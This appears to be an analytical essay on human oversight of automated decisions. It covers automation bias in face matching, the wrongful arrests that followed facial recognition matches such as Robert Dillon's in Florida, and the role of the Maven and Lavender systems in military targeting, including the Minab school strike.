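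Crews can also trust automation too much. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly to errors in automated identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Training crews only to distrust their systems might have helped in 2003, but it would make another accident like the Vincennes shootdown more likely.

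### Combining separate judgements

People and software may do better together if they judge separately. Howard and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and others as evidence of gains from combining independent judgements by forensic examiners and algorithms. Hua and colleagues also report that statistically combining independent decisions can give better results than either the person or the software alone.

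Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the gain could be. If two judges have sensitivities d₁ and d₂ and their errors are independent, the best combination has a sensitivity of

√(d₁² + d₂²)

With equal numbers of matching and mismatching pairs and a neutral criterion, an accuracy of 92.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.85, and 65.3% to about 0.79. Combining them gives a d′ of 2.96, or 93.0% accuracy, so the weaker judge adds less than one percentage point even under ideal conditions. A second judge as good as the system would raise accuracy from 92.3% to 97.8%.

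The real gain would probably be smaller, because people and the system tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Mueller and colleagues note that human accuracy on a pair of faces is correlated with the algorithm's similarity score. Still, Hua's participants were right only 78.9% of the time when they combined their first answers with the system's in their heads, while the best way of combining them would, by this calculation, have been right about 93% of the time.

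### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, the requirement gives officials a false sense of security, makes a faulty tool easier to adopt, and helps the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. The hypothetical border agency, for example, can describe its 400 searches as human decisions because a reviewer approved them.

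Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main way of regulating these tools. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy requires.

A defender of human review could reply that much of the evidence concerns untrained people comparing strangers' faces, and that other reviewers do better. The specialist examiners beat the ordinary passport officers by about 20 points, and European officials rejected at least five out of six automated matches of air passengers. Green could accept both examples, since he asks for evidence that human review works and both provide some.

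The criticism that human review legitimises bad tools depends on what an agency would have done without review. If it would have used the software anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in five spares some people a wrongful search. If the promise of review persuaded officials to buy the software, the right comparison is with having no software, and the four in five errors the reviewer misses count against the policy. Experiments on face matching can't show which case applies to a given agency, because that requires evidence about how it decided to buy the software.

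Institutional oversight also can't do everything a reviewer does. A committee that approves a passenger-screening program in advance can find out whether it flags too many innocent people, but it doesn't know that a particular passenger will be flying to a funeral. Only a reviewer looking at her case can learn that and let her go.

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the law names. But awareness may not be enough. In an experiment that Hua and colleagues describe, people followed on-screen labels even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

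### Designing a review that works

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. This records their independent judgment, but it doesn't stop them from deferring to the machine afterward. Hua's participants always answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers when the system disagreed. The first answer therefore has to affect the outcome. An agency could, for example, send every disagreement to a third person instead of letting the reviewer change her answer.

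A second reviewer adds less if she knows what the first one decided. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants leaned towards the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants who were themselves good at recognising faces were no less susceptible. EU law will require two people to verify some biometric matches separately. If each reviewer wrongly approves 30% of false matches, both will approve 9% of them if their errors are independent, but 30% if the same faces fool both reviewers.

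A reviewer who sees only alerts already knows that the software flagged a match in every case. To make the review properly blind, an agency would have to mix in pairs the software had rejected. The same problem arises when a detective puts the software's candidate into a photo line-up, since a witness may pick him because of the same resemblance that caused the software to select him.

**Hiding the score** can backfire if the verdict stays on the screen. Mueller and colleagues showed people 160 pairs of faces, of which 10% were mismatches, with advice from a real system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. A bare verdict doesn't show how close the score was to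 the threshold, and people can't hear hesitation in it as they might in a colleague's answer. It seems better to hide both the score and the verdict at first and show them later.

An agency could measure how confidence scores affect its own reviewers. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a suitable design, in which mock examiners see three candidates with high, medium or low confidence scores assigned at random. If the reviewers' choices follow the random scores, the reviewers are relying on the scores more than on the faces.

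A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer can use the extra time. The final accuracy of Hua's participants rose only from 77.6% to 79.8% when they saw the faces for 10 seconds instead of 2. At the border agency, an extra two minutes would let the reviewer read the file, which could reverse her decision. But the agency would also have to give her fewer cases rather than a longer shift. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites evidence that people get worse at spotting mismatched faces over a single long session.

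**Planted errors.** Planted cases would expose the border official, and they can also measure how many errors a more careful reviewer catches. White and colleagues suggested this in 2015 for passport checks, where nobody otherwise knows how many frauds staff miss. The test needs many cases to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If she catches 120 of 200, the range is about 53% to 67%.

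The planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, since any reviewer can reject a picture of the wrong sex. They should also be fairly rare, or the test will keep reviewers more alert than usual. Staff must be able to withdraw a planted alert before anyone acts on it, especially if the next step is to send armed police.

Testing can also identify who should review candidate lists. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the candidate-list task, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* uses a similar task to identify which passport staff should review such lists. Since long service did not predict accuracy in White's experiment, an agency that assigns the work by seniority may be choosing the wrong people.

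**Recorded reasons.** Many agencies would naturally ask for an explanation only when a reviewer overrules the machine, but the extra work gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reasons for both decisions and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Reviewers can still paste in the same sentence every time, so the auditor needs to check whether the reason mentions anything specific to the case.

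Blame can also discourage vetoes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Where a machine acts unless someone vetoes it, a supervisor may therefore expect less blame for doing nothing than for wrongly stepping in. An agency that wants her to use the veto has to judge whether her decision was reasonable given the evidence she had, even when she stops an alert that turns out to be real.

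## From a false face match to an arrest

Before Robert Dillon went to jail, a police sergeant reported the face match, an investigator looked into it, a witness picked out Dillon's photograph, the prosecutor's office received a request for a warrant, and a judge signed the warrant. Any of them might have noticed that the police had identified the wrong man.

Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in federal court in June 2026 with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The fullest account of his case is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July. It contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings. Some quote police notes and the warrant application. Others are made "upon information and belief", which means that Dillon's lawyers think they are true but can't yet prove them.

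### The photograph and the score

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and the man left. The next morning, a police officer viewed the security footage and took two pictures with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe he photographed a computer screen. They say the man's face in these pictures is partly shadowed and turned away from the camera.

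Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry but found no suspect. In late November, he sent the pictures to neighbouring police agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, had them run through face recognition software and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

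The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the restaurant. Dillon also alleges that Walters didn't tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. If the next candidate scored 71%, Dillon at least stood out from everyone else in the database. If the next three scored between 92% and 93%, the software had found four men who resembled the suspect about equally, at least three of whom were innocent.

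Picture quality also mattered. According to guidance from a US forensic science standards body, the best range for face recognition is 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and the low end is suitable only in ideal conditions. Dillon's lawyers believe the pictures fell short of such standards, though they give no pixel count.

It isn't certain which software produced the match. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) identifies it as FACES, the Pinellas County sheriff's database. The ACLU's original complaint, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), named the sheriff as a defendant, but the July version drops him and refers only to "an FRT [facial recognition technology] database".

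### A denial and a line-up

O'Connell called Dillon the day he received the match. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, which is more than 300 miles from his home, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon then called his local police. An employee there thought O'Connell's call sounded like a hoax, and someone at the Jacksonville Beach police thought it sounded like a scam. Dillon heard nothing more for eight months.

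On 10 January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been working on the night of the incident and had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, though she had not heard everything he said to the girl. According to Dillon, the police never showed the girl any photographs.

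Two days later, an analyst reported that automatic licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county between 1 and 3 November. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a driver can borrow a car or take a road without a reader. The manager's remark that the man was a regular customer is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone drives five hours to eat regularly at a particular McDonald's. If the man was a regular, the manager had almost certainly misidentified him as Dillon.

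### What the judge read

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. A judge may sign one only if there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. The judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon alleges that the application differed in several ways from what O'Connell knew.

| Subject | What O'Connell knew, according to Dillon | What the application contained |
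|---|---|---|
| The match | The pictures were poor, and department policy treated results only as leads | "a 93% match", with neither caveat |
| The manager | She had been busy and had not witnessed the whole encounter | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
| The suspect's habits | He was a regular customer | Nothing |
| Dillon's home | More than 300 miles away | Nothing |
| Dillon's answer | He denied it and described his scar | Nothing |
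| Plate readers | No record of either vehicle | Nothing |
| The line-up | One photograph at a time, then all six together | "Sequential" |

The application also noted that the manager had picked the same man Walters had identified with face recognition. A judge reading it would see two matching identifications and no contrary evidence. Dillon argues that no reasonable judge would have signed a complete application. That seems likely because the "regular customer" remark fits Dillon so poorly, though O'Connell may dispute what he knew or why he left the remark out.

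A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, in front of his wife. When Dillon protested, the deputy replied that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail and borrowed against his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. By then Dillon had been unable to work for about a month and had fallen behind on his rent. People still ask him about the accusation. That December, the Jacksonville Beach police promoted O'Connell to corporal.

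Before the lawsuit, the Jacksonville Beach police said that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, which alone decides whether to proceed. This is a poor answer to the allegation that O'Connell left out evidence, since prosecutors can't weigh evidence they don't receive. Jacksonville Beach and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office now decline to comment on pending litigation, News From The States reports.

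The Pinellas sheriff's office called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false", Good Morning America reports, and insisted that its results "are never 'matches'". In its view, as WUSF describes it, only the officer who decided there was probable cause is liable.

### Why the line-up adds so little

Dillon's lawyers argue that a witness's choice from a line-up mostly repeats the face match, though police and judges often treat it as a second piece of evidence that supports the match. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software still returns innocent people who look like him. Police then put one of these people, the candidate, in a line-up with five "fillers", people they know to be innocent. They choose the fillers to resemble the candidate, not the culprit, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. A witness who honestly looks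 for the face she remembers is therefore likely to pick the candidate.

Invented numbers can show how much this weakens her choice as evidence. Suppose the witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is in the line-up, and picks somebody 50% of the time when it isn't. If the police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as a car like his near the scene, she is no more likely to pick him than any of the fillers, so she picks him about 8% of the time. She is then about seven times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

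If the software selected an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time. She would then be only one and a half times as likely to pick a guilty suspect. If the other evidence gives a 20% chance of guilt, her choice raises that to 64% in an ordinary line-up, but only to 27% after a face search. She may feel equally certain in both cases.

The complaint goes slightly too far in claiming that the line-up "merely repeats" the software's error. The manager in Jacksonville Beach had apparently seen the man several times, so she could have remembered something that the security footage didn't show. Although a line-up after a face search can do little to incriminate a suspect, it can help to clear one, because a witness who firmly rejects the candidate gives the police a good reason to doubt the match.

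Better fillers would only partly solve the problem. Police could take them from the software's candidate list, so that all six people resembled the culprit. But then police couldn't be sure that the fillers were innocent, and a witness who picked one might have identified the real culprit.

### The same mistake in other cities

Jalil Richardson's case began in April 2025, when a man bought a car in a Jacksonville car park and later learned it was stolen. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office took an image of the seller's face from surveillance footage, and facial recognition software returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale.

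Police arrested him in March 2026. He was held for 33 days in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. But the only other step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the buyer and his brother. The second witness adds little, since both would be comparing their memories of the seller with a man the software had picked because he looked like the seller.

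Angela Lipps lived in Tennessee when US Marshals arrested her in July 2025 on a warrant from police in Fargo, North Dakota. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU list her among several people police arrested for crimes far from their homes, apparently without checking whether they could have been at the scene. Wessler is also one of Dillon's lawyers.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in the first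 county's investigation.

After two retellings, a software search run by an unknown person was being described as someone recognizing a known suspect. The detectives then compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike, but any candidate the software returned would be expected to look similar. A caution about face recognition could not have helped the detectives in those two counties if they didn't know anyone had used it.

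### A correct match and an innocent man

In another Jacksonville case, the software matched the face correctly, but police arrested the wrong man. A sex offender on the dating app Skout was trying to meet someone he believed was a 13-year-old girl, but he was writing to an undercover officer. He sent the officer two photographs, supposedly of himself, that he had copied from the Facebook page of a 38-year-old supermarket manager. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched the Pinellas database with the photographs, found the manager and arrested him, according to Biometric Update.

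After the manager posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that the episode cost him $45,000. Webster-Bass (2026) reports in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* that the deputy who arrested him is not on a list of unreliable officers. Webster-Bass calls the manager "Nick", and the press has withheld his full name to protect his job prospects.

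The police had good evidence that Nick was the man in the photographs, but they also needed evidence that he had sent the messages, because anyone can send a picture of somebody else. Even a perfect face recognition system would have made the same match. A line-up wouldn't have helped either, because everyone who knew Nick would have correctly picked him out. The police needed something that connected the account to a person, such as the phone or internet connection its owner had used.

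### Testing the rule that a match is only a lead

American police departments commonly have a rule that a face match is an investigative lead, which officers may use to decide whom to investigate but not as grounds for an arrest. The idea is sound because a wrong lead does little harm if the detective really looks for evidence that could disprove it. The detective loses some time, and an innocent person may get an awkward phone call.

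Jacksonville Beach had such a rule. Its written policy calls results from the Pinellas system "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to act on the department's own determination of identity and "not solely" on the results. Sheriff T.K. Waters of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, told a local television station that he would probably throw a detective out of his office for bringing him nothing but a face recognition hit as probable cause.

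O'Connell could claim that he followed the rule against relying solely on the match, because he also had the manager's choice. The department's policy, as Dillon's lawyers describe it, gave no guidance on what counts as corroboration, so an officer could reasonably think that a line-up was enough. The word "solely" weakens the rule, as it did the Homeland Security policy on arrests and searches, because almost any second step satisfies it, including one that is bound to agree with the first.

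Detroit and Indiana have stricter rules. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, they may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. An Indiana law gives similar protection. Either rule would apparently have blocked the warrant for Dillon and, if the sheriff's office had nothing else, the arrest of Richardson. Either would have helped Kimberlee Williams less, since police in two of the three counties reportedly didn't know where her name had come from.

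Nick's case shows that a rule requiring additional evidence also has to specify what that evidence must show. Independent evidence that he was the man in the photographs would have confirmed a true but irrelevant fact. A better test is whether the additional evidence could have cleared the suspect even though he looks exactly like the person in the picture. Time cards, payment records, phone locations and fingerprints pass this test, but a line-up or a detective's own comparison of the photographs mostly does not.

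Police could often have obtained this sort of evidence. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man at McDonald's ordered through the restaurant's app, because he didn't order at the counter. The app would normally have required a phone number, an email address or a payment method, and the lawyers allege that police never asked for the records. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

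A department could also require officers to tell the judge how they obtained the suspect's name, how good the picture was, and what evidence pointed away from the suspect. This would have helped Dillon more than another warning about accuracy. The judge could have noticed that a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach was unlikely to live in Fort Myers, but only if the application had mentioned both facts.

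### What the count of 15 leaves out

Dillon is one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on an incorrect face recognition result, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The arrests date from 2019 onwards. In more than half of the cases, a witness picked the software's candidate from a set of photographs. Most of the 15 are Black, though Dillon is white. The count is from June 2026, before the press reported Nick's arrest. He may not belong in it anyway, because his match was correct.

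The true number is almost certainly higher, partly because these cases take a long time to become public. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis became public after more than three years, and Kimberlee Williams's after nearly five. Of the 14 cases for which the complaint and local press give both the date of the arrest and the date it became public, half took eleven months or more. Other arrests from 2025 and 2026 may therefore not be public yet.

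A wrongful arrest enters the count only if someone discovers that the police used face recognition and that the match was wrong. The arrested person may not know either of these things. Prosecutors may drop the charges without explaining how the police got the name, and an innocent defendant may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. The count also excludes people whom police questioned but never arrested.

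Willie Allen Lynch isn't among the 15, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he should be. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives used the Pinellas system to identify him as the man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the ACLU describes him as the buyer. The software gave the match a low confidence rating. At his trial, the analyst who had sent his photograph to detectives testified that she didn't understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the courts didn't give him the information he wanted to challenge it.

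Even a complete list of wrongful arrests wouldn't give an error rate without the total number of police face searches, and no national total appears to be public. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be about one in 670 searches if police had run 10,000, and about one in 67,000 if they had run a million.

The rate per search can also be misleading, since most searches presumably lead to no arrest. If 100,000 searches led to 2,000 arrests and 40 of those people were innocent, the error rate would be 0.04% per search but 2% per arrest. The second figure is more useful to a judge deciding whether to sign a warrant. To calculate it, police departments would have to record which arrests began with a face search and how each case ended.

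### Whether the police or the software failed

The Pinellas sheriff's office regards these failures as "a people problem". On this view, the software worked as intended by suggesting someone who looked like the suspect, and the officer failed to investigate. Biometric Update largely agrees but calls it a police problem, arguing that "people" lets the police off too lightly. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reports that Dillon himself accepts the technology may be "a tool in the toolbox" but says it doesn't replace police work.

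This argument has a lot of merit. An hour or two of ordinary police work would probably have cleared Dillon, and checking Richardson's time cards would have cleared him. Nick's case can't be a failure of face matching. Police have also arrested innocent people because witnesses were mistaken or informants lied, and nobody has shown that arrests after a face search are wrong more often.

The technology still made a difference. O'Connell had searched local records and found nobody. Without the face search, he would have had no reason to suspect a crab fisherman on the other side of the state. A neighbour who reports a suspect usually has some reason to connect him with the place or the crime. A search of tens of millions of mugshots and driving-licence photographs can return someone with no connection to either, so the name is more likely to be wrong and needs more checking.

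The software also returns innocent people who look like the person being sought, which makes them the hardest to rule out by comparing faces. Had O'Connell picked someone at random from the same database, he would have seen at once that it was the wrong man. Because the software found a look-alike, the investigator and the manager could both compare the faces and become more confident. The mistake in Dillon's case required both a look-alike from the software and an investigation that did not go beyond the resemblance.

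Training and discipline might be enough if the fault lies with a few careless officers, but if it comes from how most people respond to a name with a score beside it, departments need rules that work even when an officer is sure the match is right. The cases come from ten states, which makes it hard to blame a single bad department. But they can't show how often officers make this mistake, because none of the lists include detectives who checked a match and dropped it.

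Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further, arguing that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use at all. At least 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using it. Whether a ban is better than a strict rule depends partly on how many crimes the searches solve, and the evidence on that is poor too. Biometric Update reports that British police don't know how much their searches of recorded images help. The arrests that London's police credit to live cameras reveal little about how useful it is to search with an old still, because an officer beside a camera can ask a person's name on the spot.

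A list of solved cases would be a start, but the police would have solved some of those crimes anyway. The list might also include convictions like Lynch's, which count as successes whether or not the software found the right man. A more informative study would follow a sample of searches from the first picture to the end of the case, including searches in which the detective rejected every candidate.

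## Choosing military targets with AI support

Several people handled the wrong identification of Robert Dillon before his arrest, and none of them corrected it. In armed forces, information about a place or a person also passes through several people before it leads to an order to attack, a process often called the kill chain. It has more reviewers than a police investigation, including lawyers, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike.

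### From intelligence to a strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists six phases in the US military's targeting process. A commander sets objectives. Staff then develop targets by finding candidates, confirming what each one is and ranking them. Next, they work out which weapons would suit. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage. Before approval, staff must also confirm that each target is a lawful military objective and estimate the harm to civilians.

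In Iran, US forces did much of their target selection with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system now combines many sources of intelligence and has worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude since late 2024. The US military has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

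| Step | What people have to settle | What Maven reportedly does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Where possible targets are | Combines radar signals, communications, and satellite and drone images |
| Identify | What each one is now | Helps recognise objects, and lists sites by type and importance |
| Check | Whether an attack is lawful and which civilians are nearby | Brings together the information that reviewers read |
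| Approve | Whether to attack, and with what | Suggests units, weapons and routes |
| Attack and assess | Whether the strike worked | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" and let a commander go from identifying a target to acting on it in one program. NDTV's *Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped* reports that, according to officials, work that used to take hours now takes minutes.

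Most of the time saved comes from gathering, sorting and matching information. Maven can also speed up the checks, but only by bringing existing records together faster. Someone still has to notice when a building has changed since its record was last updated.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express summarise.

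The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and a website. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still listed the building as part of the military site.

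An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that this tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns.

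The pictures were also seven years old, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Decoder. But that would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up and around the time the analyst noticed the changes. If so, even these pictures probably showed signs of a school, and the reviewers either didn't look closely or interpreted what they saw in light of the label.

According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts inside the platform that planners use to develop targets. Such an alert shows that a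 record is old, but not what has changed since. If hundreds of records had the same alert, it would have done little to draw attention to the school.

Planners had little time because the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack and negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before. They had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

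Even the full team would have struggled, because ten people each working 12 hours a day for three days could have spent only about 22 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. One person working the same hours would have had about two minutes per target.

The site still went through several reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

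The missiles struck during morning lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second strike hit that room. Just Security reports three strikes on the compound, while officials cited by Bloomberg say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

### How many people died, and what is still unpublished

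Estimates of the death toll differ. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says the news outlet Drop Site News found at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

Reports attribute two higher tolls to Iranian state media. Some give 168 people, mostly children, while CNN and The New Arab give 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The smaller toll is much closer to the independent counts, so the larger one may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children.

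An independent UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces carried out the attack. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The leaked Pentagon account instead concerns an outdated label. Both accounts could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more credible if the database listed the building as military.

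According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base. The mission called the attack a war crime, which is a separate question from how the mistake happened. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The officer leading the Pentagon's inquiry submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. By early July, the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. CNN's sources called this unprecedented, but a US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the inquiry's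 report until after the November midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing.

### Did AI cause it?

Whether AI caused the strike depends on which part of the process the claim is about.

| Link in the chain | What reportedly went wrong | Known part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| The record | The database still listed the school as military | None |
| The 2019 warning | The analyst's note never reached the target database | None, because the two systems weren't linked |
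| Target selection | The school became a recommended first-day target | Maven processed the list and helped rank it |
| The timetable | Staff had days to assess more than 1,000 targets | Software made such a long list more manageable |
| Human review | Reviewers accepted the wrong label | Some staff expected Maven to flag old data |
| Civilian-harm review | Nobody from the team looked at the site | None, because the cause was a staff cut |
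| Approval | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | None known |

People classified the site of the Minab school when it was part of the base and later failed to correct the record. The same kind of error happened in 1999, when US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. No public evidence suggests that an image classifier mistook the school for a naval building, and in March 2026 officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error at Minab.

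It is harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Planners wanted to hit IRGC naval sites, and the database listed the school as one, so people compiling a target list by hand could easily have included it. But with slower tools, they might have had to choose fewer targets, and they might have left the school off or checked it more carefully.

The evidence best supports the narrower claim that reliance on Maven weakened human review. If staff thought the software would catch old data, they had less reason to look for it themselves. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The claim still relies on unnamed officials, and it is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that the software did warn of old data and commanders ignored the warning. The two accounts may describe different programs or different people. System logs and interviews could establish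 which alerts appeared and who saw them.

Palantir denies that Maven was to blame. The company says that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. It is probably right about the label itself. The over-reliance is a separate problem, and responsibility for it depends partly on what Palantir and the military had told staff about the checks Maven performed. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir built tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. This suggests that such an automated check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier software was defective.

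David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, said of the strike, "It was a human that decided, and it was helped by AI with targeting." He qualified this with "I believe", but it matches what is known about the approval. Under the four degrees of delegation, Maven could recommend a target but needed a person's approval before anything happened. His remark does not show how much the people who approved the strike knew. A commander may weigh a target carefully and still decide wrongly because everyone who briefed him used the same bad record.

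Adding reviewers does little to solve this if they all take the label from the same database and none checks it against another source.

### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the outlet that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

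These figures measure recognition, such as telling a tank from a lorry, not the share of Maven's recommended targets that are lawful. At Minab, a classifier could have correctly identified a building without helping to establish who was using it. The single percentage also doesn't show whether Maven mostly missed military objects or mistook civilian ones for military ones. The second error is more likely to put civilians on a target list. The data are at least two years old, and Palantir has changed the system since.

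### Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender system reportedly produced labels itself, rather than only ranking sites that people had labelled. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, described the system in April 2024 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

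The officers said that a manual check of several hundred cases had found the system to be about 90% accurate. An officer often spent only about 20 seconds reviewing a person the system had marked before authorising the bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 90% figure was the list's precision and held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking whether the target was male would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not civilian men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The precision depends on who counts as a militant and where the army sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold would lengthen the list and probably raise the proportion of civilians on it.

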